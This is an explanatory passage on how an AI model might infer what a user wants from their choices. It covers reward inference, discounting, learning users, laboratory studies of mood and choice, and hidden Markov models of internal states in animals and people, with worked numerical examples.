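The assistant can also learn from tasks in which it already knows what the person is trying to do. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learned to infer rewards directly from behaviour without a model of how the demonstrator plans. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. After training on 1,280 tasks, the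 network inferred rewards for new goals from these gestures. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. The network also did well on a simpler task in which the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, the sort of systematic mistake that defeats methods that assume good planning.

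Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this approach does as well as the behaviour allows. If two different wants produce the same behaviour, it can only average over them. The behaviour must also come from the same distribution in training and in use. With people, the training data might come from volunteers asked to fetch a red cup. The assistant then has to assume that the volunteers are trying to fetch it, and that their mistakes resemble the ones people make when choosing lunch or trying to quit smoking.

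### Does computational rationality settle it?

Computational rationality treats behaviour as the best policy available to a person with specified cognitive limits and beliefs. This approach might seem to get the missing assumption from psychology, so that nobody has to judge what counts as a mistake.

The definition does exclude some bad explanations. If a user understands both options and is able to choose either, the user will not pick the worse one, which rules out the anti-greedy planner. But the definition relies on the user's limits being stated. If the assistant may instead choose the limits to fit the behaviour, it can suppose that they are so tight that only one policy is possible for this user. That policy is then the best available whatever the user wants, which brings back the indifferent planner. If the assistant may choose the user's beliefs, the problem from the poker example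 returns, where both players choose their best action given what they believe about the opponent's hand, yet want opposite things.

The approach therefore helps to the extent that the assistant can learn about the user's limits and beliefs from something other than the choices it is trying to explain, such as a memory test or a record of what the user has been told. Armstrong and Mindermann object to a more ambitious version, which would explain biases as good solutions to problems our ancestors faced. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what would best spread their genes. People who use contraception are a counterexample to that assumption.

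Someone also has to decide what counts as a limit. A user who never plans more than a day ahead may be unable to, or may dislike planning. Computational rationality is a normative assumption too. It is still useful because it replaces a vague question about mistakes with questions about memory and beliefs that psychologists know how to study.

### When the planner is known but impatient

Suppose the assistant is told that its user has a softmax planner with a particular beta. It can then work out the differences between the options' values from how often the user chooses each one, but not the values themselves, because adding the same number to all of them wouldn't change those frequencies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the assistant can determine the values exactly if it knows of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation.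 For example, if staying in is worth 0 and a user with a beta of 1 goes out 88 percent of the time, going out is worth about 2.

Not knowing the zero point is harmless for a single decision, but it matters when the user discounts hyperbolically, even if the assistant knows the exact discount rate. Suppose a user with k = 1 can have 1 unit of utility today or 10 units in four days. The later option feels like 10/5 = 2, so the user prefers to wait by a margin of 1 and, at a beta of 1, will wait 73 percent of the time. Now suppose another user with the same k and beta must lose 2 units today or 5 in four days. The later loss feels like −1, so this user prefers to wait by the same margin and does so equally often. An assistant that sees only "now" or "later" cannot tell these users apart, even though, without discounting, the first is better off waiting and the second is better off taking the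 loss today.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very general. They study softmax versions of naive users like Alice, sophisticated users like Beth, and resolute users, who stick to the preferences they had at the start. A resolute Alice would have walked past D2 to the cafe.

Skalse and Abate work out exactly what perfect knowledge of a naive or sophisticated user's choices reveals about the user's utility function. The choices determine it up to changes that, as the user sees it, raise or lower the value of every action in a situation by the same amount. Skalse and Abate also show, for all three kinds of user, that in almost any environment where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, each utility function has an alternative that produces identical choices but has a different best policy for someone who discounts exponentially. The result excludes only exponential discounters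 who give the next step exactly the same weight as the user does. The assistant can therefore predict an impatient user perfectly and still not know what a patient version of that user would choose.

Outside information can help the assistant tell the two users in the example apart. If both could also do nothing, and the assistant knew that doing nothing was worth 0, it would see the first user do nothing 9 percent of the time and the second 67 percent. The diner model also relied on outside information, since Evans and colleagues bounded the utilities before they looked at any walks.

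### Users who are still learning

So far the user has had fixed habits. Someone new to films may watch a bit of everything before settling on thrillers, and an assistant that treats the early choices as settled tastes will misjudge what this person likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that sees which films such a user picks but not how much the user enjoys them. What the assistant can learn about the user's preferences depends on how the user learns.

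The first case is a "no-regret" user, whose total missed enjoyment from not always picking the best kind of film grows more slowly than the number of films. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1 per film and the total missed is 10 after 100 films and 100 after 10,000, the average loss has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01 per film.

An assistant can serve this user by recommending whatever the user picked last time. It has to guess its first recommendation, but each later one repeats the user's previous choice. In total, it therefore misses at most as much enjoyment as the user does, plus 1 for the first guess. In a task with several situations, it copies the user's last choice in the same situation and may have to guess once in each.

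But the assistant can't learn how much this user likes anything else. Suppose the user picks a thriller every time. That choice is optimal for someone who values thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0, and also for someone who values both at 0.5. Whatever the assistant guesses, its error will average at least 0.35 per film for one of these two people, however many choices it sees. This matters when no thrillers are available, because a comedy would suit the second person just as well but be worthless to the first.

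The assistant can do better with a user who chooses by softmax. The user estimates how enjoyable each kind of film is, and the estimates approach the truth over time. The assistant counts how often the user picks each kind and takes the logarithms of the counts. If the user picks 73 thrillers and 27 comedies with a beta of 1, the assistant estimates that thrillers are better by log(73/27), or about 1. The early, badly informed choices stay in the count, but later ones gradually outweigh them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the user's total error grows like the square root of the number of films, the assistant's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error tends to zero. This holds as long as the user keeps picking every kind of film with a probability that doesn't shrink towards zero. They conjecture that similar guarantees hold for predicting the user's choice probabilities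 and best option.

The bound gets much weaker when the user rarely picks a certain kind of film. If a user values thrillers 2 points above comedies, they pick a comedy 12 percent of the time with a beta of 1, but only about once in 22,000 films with a beta of 5. Users who pick their favourite more reliably therefore give the assistant less evidence of how much they like everything else.

Both models assume that the user eventually gets things right, which is also a normative assumption. The smoker who wishes to quit is not a no-regret learner, and an assistant that copied the smoker's last choice would keep offering cigarettes. A film-goer who never hears about documentaries will not learn their true value either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that their softmax user is not a realistic model of bounded rationality, because choosing in exact proportion to exp(beta times value) requires knowing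 every value perfectly.

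## How mood changes people's choices

To tell wants from mistakes, an assistant needs information from outside the choices it is trying to explain. Psychologists can get some of that information about mood by putting people in a good or bad mood for reasons unrelated to the options, then checking whether their choices change.

### A rigged quiz and a test of grip

In *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018) changed people's moods with a general-knowledge quiz. After each answer, the participant either saw a smiling face and heard a bell, or saw a grimace and heard a buzzer. In some stretches the questions were easy, and up to half of the wrong answers were still followed by the smiling face. In others the questions were hard, and every wrong answer was followed by the buzzer.

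Between questions, participants chose whether to accept a challenge, which was to squeeze a handgrip so that the force peaked inside a target window, at about a quarter of their full strength. They won between 1 and 5 euros if they succeeded and lost between 1 and 5 euros if they failed. Anyone who declined still had to squeeze, but could win or lose only 50 cents. Participants never learned how their squeezes had gone, and they knew that the quiz did not affect the challenge.

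Three groups of healthy young adults took part. The first 15 helped the researchers settle on a model of choice, the next 23 also rated their mood or their confidence on a scale, and the last 23 did the task in a brain scanner without giving ratings. In all three groups the same equation fitted best:

U(accept) = p × g × gain − (1 − p) × l × loss

Here p is the person's own estimate of the chance of success, which depends on the size of the target. The weights the person puts on gains and losses are g and l. A softmax rule turns this value into a probability of accepting.

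One way mood could affect choices is by changing the weights. Suppose a challenge offers an even chance of winning or losing 3 euros. If both weights are 1, the challenge is worth 0, and someone with a beta of 1 who values declining at 0 accepts half the time. If a low mood cuts g to 0.9 and raises l to 1.2, the value falls to −0.45 and the person accepts 39 percent of the time. With 5 euros at stake, the person would accept 32 percent of the time, because the same change in weights lowers the value more when the stakes are higher.

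In the second group, people rated their mood higher during the easy stretches, and when their mood was higher they accepted more challenges than the equation predicted. For the third group, the researchers estimated mood from the activity of two brain regions just before each choice. Between the lowest and highest estimated mood, acceptance rose by only about 4 percentage points across all choices, but by about 15 points among uncertain choices, where the equation put the chance of accepting between one sixth and five sixths. As estimated mood rose, people gave less weight to losses. The evidence that they also gave more weight to gains is weaker, since that effect reached significance only in a test that is less sensitive to one unusual participant.

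### Waiting, climbing stairs and copying nonsense

Members of the same laboratory later asked whether mood affects only choices about risk or any choice in which people accept a drawback to get more. Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023), in *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, gave a similar quiz to 102 people, in two sessions about two weeks apart. Participants got positive feedback 76 percent of the time in the good stretches and 22 percent in the bad ones. After each answer, they chose between a small sum with no drawback and 30 euros with one, and then rated their mood. The drawback was a risk of losing 10 euros instead, a wait of up to a year, a climb of up to twelve flights of stairs, or pages of text to copy out in an invented language. All the choices were hypothetical.

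The software adjusted the offers after every choice to keep each person close to indifference, where mood should matter most. This also worked against finding an effect of mood, because it made the costly option more attractive whenever someone began to refuse it. People still chose the costly option 5.1 percentage points more often in the good stretches. The difference ranged from 3.4 to 7.3 points across the four costs and was about the same in both sessions. It just missed statistical significance for at least one cost taken alone.

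The latest bell or buzzer had a larger effect on people's choices than the mood they had reported before it, but that mood also predicted their choices. Participants whose mood changed more between good and bad stretches also changed their choices more, but the amount of positive feedback they had received did not predict how much their choices changed.

In the fitted equations, each cost lowers the value of the 30 euros in its own way:

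- Risk: w × 30 × q − k × 10 × (1 − q), where q is the chance of winning
- Delay: w × 30 × exp(−k × D), where D is the wait
- Effort: w × 30 − k × E², where E is the amount of climbing or copying

The weight on money, w, is the same throughout, while k differs for each of the four costs. The probability of choosing the costly option is then

1 / (1 + exp(−b × (1 + m × mood) − beta × V)),

where V is the value of the costly option minus that of the free one, b is a general leaning towards costly options, and m measures the effect of mood. Heerema and colleagues describe the result as a bonus that a good mood adds to the costly option, whatever the reward or the cost. (As printed, the equation multiplies mood by b, so it gives this result only when b is positive.) The bonus explained the choices far better than a version in which mood changed w.

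Such a bonus would matter little to an assistant. Near even odds, a difference of 5.1 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.2 in beta × V. The user from the earlier examples, who goes out 88 percent of the time, would go out 89 percent of the time in the good mood and 87 percent in the bad one. A mood of this strength could not produce seven refusals in a row. A period of really low mood might, but the quiz moods lasted minutes, and Heerema and colleagues leave open whether the same bias appears over days or months.

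In an earlier study with the same kinds of choices, mental fatigue made people less willing to wait or make an effort, as a bad mood does, but unlike a bad mood it did not change their willingness to take risks. If this holds outside the laboratory, a user who has stopped making an effort but takes risks as usual is more likely to be tired than in a bad mood.

### Mood as a running average of surprises

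These experiments show that mood can change choices, but they don't explain why people have moods. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that mood helps people learn. They start from evidence that happiness depends less on how well things are going than on whether they are going better than expected. In their account, mood is a running average of recent surprises, where a surprise is the outcome minus the expectation.

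Their example is an animal that feeds on fruit. When spring comes, all the trees begin to bear more, and an animal that learned about each tree separately would be slow to notice. But it gets a pleasant surprise at one tree after another, and its mood rises. The good mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster and catches up with the season. In a simplified form, the two rules are

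new expectation = expectation + a × (surprise + f × mood)

new mood = mood + c × (surprise − mood),

where a and c set the speed of learning and f sets how strongly mood colours what happens.

Suppose someone expects an evening out to be worth 5, and the evenings improve by one point each time until they level off at 10. The table uses a = 0.5, c = 0.5 and f = 1. For comparison, it also shows the expectations of a person whose mood does not affect learning (f = 0).

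| Evening | Outcome | Expected if f = 0 | Expected if f = 1 | Surprise if f = 1 | Mood afterwards if f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.25 | 6.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.13 | 7.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.06 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 10 | 9.03 | 10.13 | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 10 | 9.52 | 10.63 | −0.63 | −0.06 |

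On the fifth evening, the person with moods is wrong by 1 point and the other person by almost 2. But when the improvement stops, the person with moods expects too much. By the end of the seventh evening, their mood is slightly below neutral, although every evening is now twice as good as they first expected. Eldar and colleagues accept that moods can make people see momentum where there is none. The argument depends on good things tending to come together or in sequence, as fruit does and as success at work or in friendship often does.

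In this account, mood affects choices through learning. Heerema and colleagues favor a more direct explanation, because their participants changed their choices without seeing the results of any of them. They suggest that a good mood represents a general expectation that effort will pay off, which makes people readier to act at once.

Researchers still disagree about whether surprises or the outcomes themselves drive mood. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, had more than a thousand people gamble at even odds and report how happy they were every two or three rounds. In every sample, surprises affected happiness more than the gamble's expected value did. People with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to surprises. Those with more anxiety-specific symptoms seemed to react more, though this link was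 significant in only one of the three non-clinical samples and in the pooled data.

Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, reached a different answer using a lottery, the quiz and a set of puzzles. The best-fitting model used outcomes but not expectations. It also allowed mood to affect how good each outcome seemed, but on average this effect was indistinguishable from zero. They also found a problem with the work of Vinckier and colleagues, who had asked for mood ratings only every third trial and filled the gaps with straight lines. In simulations, this method favoured needlessly complex models, including the one Vinckier and colleagues had selected for mood. The details of that model are therefore doubtful, but their finding that mood goes with choices does not depend on it.

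The disagreement matters for a user whose life has settled at a good level. Their mood will drift back to neutral if it depends on surprises, but stay high if it depends on outcomes.

### When the mechanism misfires

If a good mood makes rewards seem better, and better rewards improve the mood, each can strengthen the other. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, simulated someone who receives a reward of 10 every time. When mood had no effect on how the reward seemed, the person learned its value and their mood settled. When the best mood made the reward seem 20 percent larger and the worst mood made it seem correspondingly smaller, the person came to expect too much, was disappointed, came to expect too little, and was then pleasantly surprised. Their mood kept swinging even though the reward stayed the same.

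Eldar and Niv also tested 56 people, who learned by trial and error which slot machines paid a 25-cent prize most often. After the first game, half of them won $7 in a wheel-of-fortune draw and the rest lost $7. They then played two more games with new machines. At the end, they chose between machines from different games that paid equally often. Among people who scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood, the winners favoured machines from the games after the draw, and the losers favoured machines from the game before it. Low scorers showed no such bias. The result only just reached statistical significance in each of the two groups tested.

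The mood difference between winners and losers was no longer significant by the third game, so the final choices probably reflect values people learned in an earlier mood. An assistant that knew only the user's present mood would miss this. For example, a user might keep avoiding a good restaurant because they first ate there during a bad week.

People with bipolar disorder have extreme mood swings, so studying them is a natural way to test the theory. *Misperceiving Momentum* (Moningka and Mason, 2024) compared 21 patients, none of them in a major episode, with 21 similar people without the disorder. While in a brain scanner, each person bet on 272 spins of a roulette wheel, with known odds of 25 or 75 percent and stakes of 3 or 9 pounds. The researchers calculated two versions of the surprise at each result, one accurate and one inflated or deflated by the run of recent surprises. They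 then looked at activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to surprises.

Activity there also followed the distorted surprises in the patients (p = 0.006) but not in the comparison group (p = 0.22). However, a direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.075). The researchers had also predicted that the ventral striatum would be more tightly linked in patients to the anterior insula, a region that follows recent results, but they found the opposite. Participants did not rate their mood during the task, and all the bets in a given round had the same odds, so the choices could not show whether a run of luck made anyone bolder. The study gives some support to the idea that the loop operates in bipolar disorder, but it does not establish that the loop is stronger in people with the disorder than in others.

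### Mixed results on risk

Other studies of mood and risk have less consistent results. In the first pilot for the experiment with stairs and copying, Heerema and colleagues found no significant effect of mood on the choices of 25 people. A second pilot, with 21 people and some choices that counted for real, found an effect about as large as the one in the experiment itself. *Impact of Induced Moods, Sensation Seeking, and Emotional Contagion on Economic Decisions* reports no significant overall difference in gambling between people in sad, neutral and joyful moods (p = 0.192). An effect of a few points is easy to miss if most of the gambles are clearly good or clearly bad.

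Small effects don't explain all of the conflict, because some results go in opposite directions. *Why take the risk?* summarises research in which people with depression often take more risks, while people made sad in experiments mostly take fewer. But Wang and colleagues found that the symptoms shared by depression and anxiety were associated with more caution about risk. Some people also act rashly when they have strong feelings of any kind. *Emotion-related impulsivity and risky decision-making* pooled 51 studies of nearly 15,000 people and found a small but consistent link between this trait and risk-taking. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a user in a low mood will avoid risks, or that depression affects choices in the same way as a brief low mood. It may have to learn how mood affects each user.

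### Wants, expectations or care

Suppose a low mood cuts a user's chance of going out from 88 to 50 percent. The mood might have changed what the user wants, what they expect, or how carefully they choose. Any of these changes can produce this drop, but they lead to different choices when the user faces other offers.

In the table below, staying in is worth 1, the favourite outing 3 and the dull party −1, and beta is 1. A good evening at the outing or the party is worth 5 more than a bad one, and the user normally thinks a good evening has an 80 percent chance. The last column shows an outing that the user knows will be worth 3 in their normal mood.

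| What the low mood changes | Favourite outing | Dull party | Outing with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Wants: any outing is worth 2 less | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Expectations: the chance of a good evening falls to 40% | 50% | 2% | 88% |
| Care: beta falls to 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A careless user goes to more bad parties and fewer good ones. The experiments show little sign of this pattern. Heerema and colleagues kept their offers close to the point where people are indifferent between the options. A lower beta would hardly change how often people choose either option there, yet choices shifted consistently in one direction. Eldar and Niv allowed for changes in beta between games and still found that people were biased towards machines they had encountered in a good mood.

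Mood may also change choices by changing what people expect, which is harder to rule out. In the grip experiment, the quiz changed people's mood ratings but not their confidence in the next squeeze. A model in which mood changed how precise people thought their grip was, and so their estimated chance of success, also did poorly. When Eldar and Niv asked people how often each machine paid out, the wheel of fortune had not biased their answers. These results suggest that mood did not change beliefs about the odds. But Zhao and Zhou, in *Do incidental positive emotions induce more optimistic expectations of decision outcomes?*, report from recordings of brain activity that emotions unrelated to a decision lead people to expect outcomes that match those emotions. People can also be pessimistic about things other than odds. Someone in a low mood may know how many stairs there are but expect the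 climb to be more miserable than it will be. Asking about probabilities would not reveal that, but asking people to predict how the climb will feel, and then asking how it felt, might.

The two main experiments disagree about how mood changes wants. Vinckier and colleagues found that mood changed the weights on gains and losses, and that a fixed bonus was implausible. Heerema and colleagues found a fixed bonus and rejected a change in the weight on rewards. The tasks differed, and Vinckier and colleagues inferred mood from brain activity, while Heerema and colleagues used ratings. Heerema and colleagues also did not fit a model in which mood changes the weights on costs, because it would have needed four extra parameters, so they have not ruled out something like the earlier result on losses. Varying the stakes widely could settle the disagreement, because a fixed bonus would shift beta ×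 V by the same amount for a 3-euro prize as for a 30-euro one, while a change in the weights would produce a shift that grows with the stakes.

### Is a choice made in a low mood a mistake?

Mood's effect on choices is easiest to call a mistake in laboratory experiments. Hearing a buzzer after a question about *Moby Dick* gives participants no reason to turn down 30 euros, and those who noticed its influence would probably want to discount it. Heerema and colleagues call the effect irrational when, as here, the cause of the mood has nothing to do with the options. They think people could counteract it by reasoning about the consequences, or just by realising that their mood might be influencing them. It is unclear whether regulating an emotion changes choices in a predictable direction. *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity* found that people who reinterpreted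 their feelings made less risky choices, but several earlier studies linked regulating emotions to taking more risks.

The fruit trees example also supports the opposite view. If several things have gone badly lately, the next one may well go badly too, so it is sensible to save one's effort. A mood can carry this information even when the person can't say where it came from. Even if the mood is wrong about the world, it may reduce how much people enjoy things as well as how much they expect to. In Eldar and Niv's experiment, the ventral striatum and nearby areas also responded less to later prizes in people with unstable moods who had lost at the wheel. If the cinema would be less fun for a user tonight because of a low mood, staying in is the right choice.

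These experiments cannot show which of the two views is right, because none recorded whether people were later glad of their choices. Heerema and colleagues' participants never climbed the stairs or waited for the money. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that even a full record of people's choices would not show which view is right.

The timing of the consequences seems to matter. A user who turns down tonight's outing will spend the evening in the mood that made the choice, so there is a good case for treating the refusal as what they want. A user who turns down 30 euros payable in nine months will probably be in a different mood when the money is due, so that refusal is better described as a mistake. Many real choices fall between these. Someone who cancels an August holiday on a bad Monday may be right about how they feel that day but wrong about how they will feel in August.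 How far an assistant should act on its guess about a user's mood is a separate question.

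## Recognising a hidden state from a record of choices

An assistant usually has only a dated record of what its user did. It can't manipulate the user's mood to see how their choices change. But a mood that lasts for days shows up in the record as a run of unusual choices. A hidden Markov model uses such runs to estimate which state the user was in on each day.

### Ten evenings

In an invented example, someone who likes going out does so with probability 0.9 in a normal mood and 0.2 in a low mood. Someone who likes staying in goes out with probability 0.1 whatever their mood. Moods are low on a fifth of days. The assistant starts by giving both kinds of user equal probability, then sees its user go out for three evenings and stay in for seven.

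Suppose first that the assistant treats the user's mood as independent from one evening to the next. A user who likes going out then goes out with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The probability of the record is 0.76³ × 0.24⁷ = 0.000020 for this user and 0.1³ × 0.9⁷ = 0.000478 for one who likes staying in. The assistant concludes there is only a 4 percent chance that its user likes going out.

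A hidden Markov model replaces the fresh draw with a transition table, which gives the chance of each mood tomorrow given the mood today:

| Mood today | Normal tomorrow | Low tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Low moods still take up a fifth of all days, because 0.8 × 0.025 equals 0.2 × 0.1, but each one now lasts ten days on average.

The assistant keeps a weight for each mood, which is the probability of the record so far together with that mood tonight. After each evening it applies the forward update:

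new weight of mood k = chance of tonight's choice in mood k × sum over moods j of (old weight of j × chance of moving from j to k).

For a user who likes going out, the weights after the first outing are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for normal and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for low. After the second, they are 0.9 × (0.72 × 0.975 + 0.04 × 0.1) = 0.635 for normal and 0.2 × (0.72 × 0.025 + 0.04 × 0.9) = 0.011 for low. The table continues from the third outing. The last two columns show the probability that the user likes going out.

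| Evenings in so far | Likes going out, normal mood | Likes going out, low mood | Likes staying in | Probability with hidden state | Probability with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55854 | 0.00512 | 0.00100 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.05451 | 0.01486 | 0.00090 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.00546 | 0.01179 | 0.00081 | 96% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.00065 | 0.00860 | 0.00073 | 93% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.00008 | 0.00447 | 0.00059 | 89% | 37% |
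| 7 | 0.00004 | 0.00232 | 0.00048 | 83% | 4% |

The two models diverge after about three refusals. With fresh noise, each evening in is a separate coincidence if the user likes going out, so it multiplies the odds that they do by 0.24/0.9, or about 0.27. With a hidden state, a user who likes going out has to fall into a low mood only once. After that, each further evening in has a probability of about 0.72 (a 0.9 chance that the mood continues times a 0.8 chance of staying in), not far below the 0.9 for someone who likes staying in.

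If the noise is fresh each evening, the order of the evenings makes no difference, so any record with three outings in ten gives a 4 percent probability that the user likes going out. With a hidden state, outings on the third, sixth and ninth evenings would give about 25 percent, because no single spell of low mood fits that pattern well. Seven evenings in followed by three out would give 83 percent again, and if the user does like going out, the assistant would be 94 percent sure that their mood was back to normal.

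The models also make different predictions about later evenings. After the original record, the fresh-noise model predicts a 13 percent chance of an outing on any later evening. The hidden-state model predicts 25 percent for tomorrow and 58 percent for two weeks later. An assistant using the hidden-state model would hold back its suggestions for now and try again later. It would not wait indefinitely, because after fourteen evenings at home it would assign almost equal probabilities to the user's possible preferences.

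### Learning the numbers

In the example the assistant knew every probability in advance. In practice it would have to learn most of them. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, did this with a GLM-HMM, a hidden Markov model in which each state has its own choice rule (a generalised linear model, or GLM). With two options, left and right, the rule for state k is

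P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sum of each input × its weight in state k))).

This is softmax choice with weights that depend on the state. For an assistant's user, the inputs might be the difference in value between two options, what the user chose last time, and a constant. A large weight on value works like a large beta, while a small weight on value with a large constant describes someone who usually makes the same choice whatever the options are.

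The usual way to learn the weights and the transition table is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Starting from a first guess at the numbers, the expectation step runs the forward update through the record and a similar update backwards from the end. Together, the two updates give the probability of each state on each day, given the whole record. Later choices can change these probabilities a lot. On the first evening that a user who likes going out stays in, the forward update puts the chance of a low mood at 21 percent, but the six refusals that follow raise it to 89 percent.

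The maximisation step then re-estimates the numbers. If the probabilities add up to 40 days in a low mood, of which 4 led to a normal day, the new chance of recovery is 4/40 = 0.1. It also refits each state's weights to all the choices, counting each choice in proportion to the probability that the user was in that state. Repeating the two steps never makes the fit worse, but it can end at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so Ashwood and colleagues started from 20 different guesses.

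The modeller also has to choose the number of states. More states always allow a closer fit to the data the model is trained on. A model with ten states, one per evening, could reproduce the ten evenings exactly and still not help predict the eleventh. Ashwood and colleagues therefore fitted each model to 80 percent of the sessions and scored it on the rest, where useless extra states tend to lower the score.

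### Mice that drift off

Ashwood and colleagues studied 37 trained mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes very faintly, and the mouse turned a wheel to indicate which side. A correct answer earned water.

Trained mice sometimes get even easy trials wrong. The standard explanation was that a mouse ignores the pattern on a fixed share of trials, scattered at random. This is the fresh-noise model again, equivalent to a hidden Markov model in which the chance of each state on the next trial doesn't depend on the current state. Ashwood and colleagues point out that a model with lasting states can produce exactly the same average accuracy, however faint the pattern is, so we can tell the two models apart only by looking at the order of the trials.

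The order of choices was evidence for lasting states in all 37 mice. Most had an "engaged" state, in which they followed the pattern closely, and two "biased" states, in which they tended to choose left or right. The typical engaged spell lasted 24 trials and the typical biased one 12 or 13. If mice instead ignored the pattern on a random fifth of trials, each spell of ignoring it would last 1.25 trials on average. One mouse was right on 80 percent of trials overall, but on 90 percent when engaged and about 60 percent when biased.

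For that mouse, 900 unseen trials were about 10^24 times more likely under the three-state model than under the standard one. Yet across all the mice, the model predicted choices with only 2.8 percent higher accuracy than the standard model. A small advantage on each trial multiplies into a huge ratio over 900 trials, so such ratios are good evidence that the states exist but a poor guide to how much an assistant would gain by tracking them.

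Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024) had more success with the same method in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*. They trained 13 mice to sort sounds or images by licking to the left or right, and counted not responding as a third choice. For one mouse, a single-state model predicted 70 percent of choices and a four-state model 78 percent. Across all the mice, multi-state models averaged 75.7 percent, an improvement of 10.8 percent over the single-state model. Every mouse had a state in which it mostly stopped responding, which a model limited to left and right would have missed. An assistant should likewise record the suggestions its user ignores, as well as those the user accepts or refuses.

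In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, Priestley, Chiew and colleagues (2025) studied four monkeys that offer the closest animal parallel to the user with the evenings. The monkeys saw one offer at a time, each with its own reward size and chance of paying out, and either pursued it or let it pass. A model with two hidden states fitted every monkey's choices best. In the main model, the states differed only in how ready the monkey was to pursue any offer, whatever it was worth, much like the bonus that Heerema and colleagues found in people in a good mood. Satiety, fatigue and time spent on the task did not explain the states.

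### Pupils, pauses and the time of day

A state inferred from choices is more believable if it predicts something besides those choices. Priestley and colleagues found that their monkeys responded faster and had larger pupils in the more motivated state, although the model used neither measure. When the researchers used ultrasound to disrupt the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem that supplies serotonin, switching between states changed. This supports the idea that the states correspond to something in the brain more strongly than a correlation would.

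Hulsey and colleagues tried to recognise the states using only pupil size, facial movement, running speed, and how much each had varied over the last ten trials. They could tell the best-performing state from the unresponsive one 88 percent of the time, and from the biased states 78 percent of the time. Mice were most likely to perform well when their pupils were mid-sized, and the ideal size differed from mouse to mouse. A device that treated large pupils as a sign of motivation, as the monkeys' results might suggest, would therefore misclassify an over-aroused mouse. It would need a baseline for each individual and task.

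An assistant can add such a signal to the forward update by multiplying each mood's weight by the chance of seeing the signal in that mood. Suppose the user in the invented example takes unusually long to reply on the first evening in, and such delays are four times as common in low moods. If the user likes going out, the chance of a low mood immediately rises from 21 to 52 percent.

An assistant can get reply times and the time of day more easily than pupil size, and Senne, Xia and colleagues (2026) found both informative in *Diurnal rhythms of choice*. They collected 562,645 trials from 18 rats housed in chambers where they could do the task at any hour. On each trial, a rat watched two flickering lights and had to choose the one that flashed more often. The model treated each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence to a threshold, and let the speed of the build-up, the threshold and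 other settings differ between four states. In one rat, a slow and accurate "patient" state dominated in the dark, while faster and less accurate states were more common in the light and around feeding time. Accurate states were also more common in the dark across the whole group.

A GLM-HMM that used only the choices found similar states but inferred longer spells in each, probably because response times help to detect a switch. Response times can also distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices. A rat that makes more mistakes may be seeing the lights less well or settling for less evidence, and these affect its response times differently.

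### What makes the state change

An assistant that knew what brings on a low spell could predict it, or perhaps help to prevent it. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, let the transition table depend on recent events. The chance of moving from state i to state j is proportional to

exp(B for that pair of states + sum of each recent event × its weight for state j),

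where B sets how common the move is when nothing unusual has happened. The data came from a project with 123 mice, but the researchers fitted the model to 37 of them. These are probably the same 37 as in the earlier study, since both teams used the same laboratory network's data and a similar rule for selecting animals, so the results are not an independent replication. The new analysis did cover whole sessions, in which the pattern appeared on one side 80 percent of the time for a while and then on the other.

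The mice were more likely to disengage after earning a lot of water, perhaps because they were no longer thirsty. Priestley and colleagues' monkeys instead became more motivated when rewards had recently been plentiful. A run of good evenings could likewise leave one user wanting more and another wanting a rest, so an assistant would have to learn which way each user responds.

Disengaged mice could still do well, because those in a biased state tended to favour the side where the pattern was currently more likely to appear. Similarly, someone who stops weighing up each evening's options and goes to the usual place may save effort and still have almost as good an evening.

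### From mice to people

Ashwood and colleagues also fitted the model to 27 people who judged which of two clouds of moving dots moved more coherently. For 24 of them, a model with two or three states described their choices better than one with scattered lapses, and a typical session of about 500 trials contained six switches between states. But the advantage over the standard model was only about a seventh as large as for the example mouse. People's states also differed from those of the mice. People stayed fairly attentive in each of their two states, and leaned towards answering "more" in one and "less" in the other.

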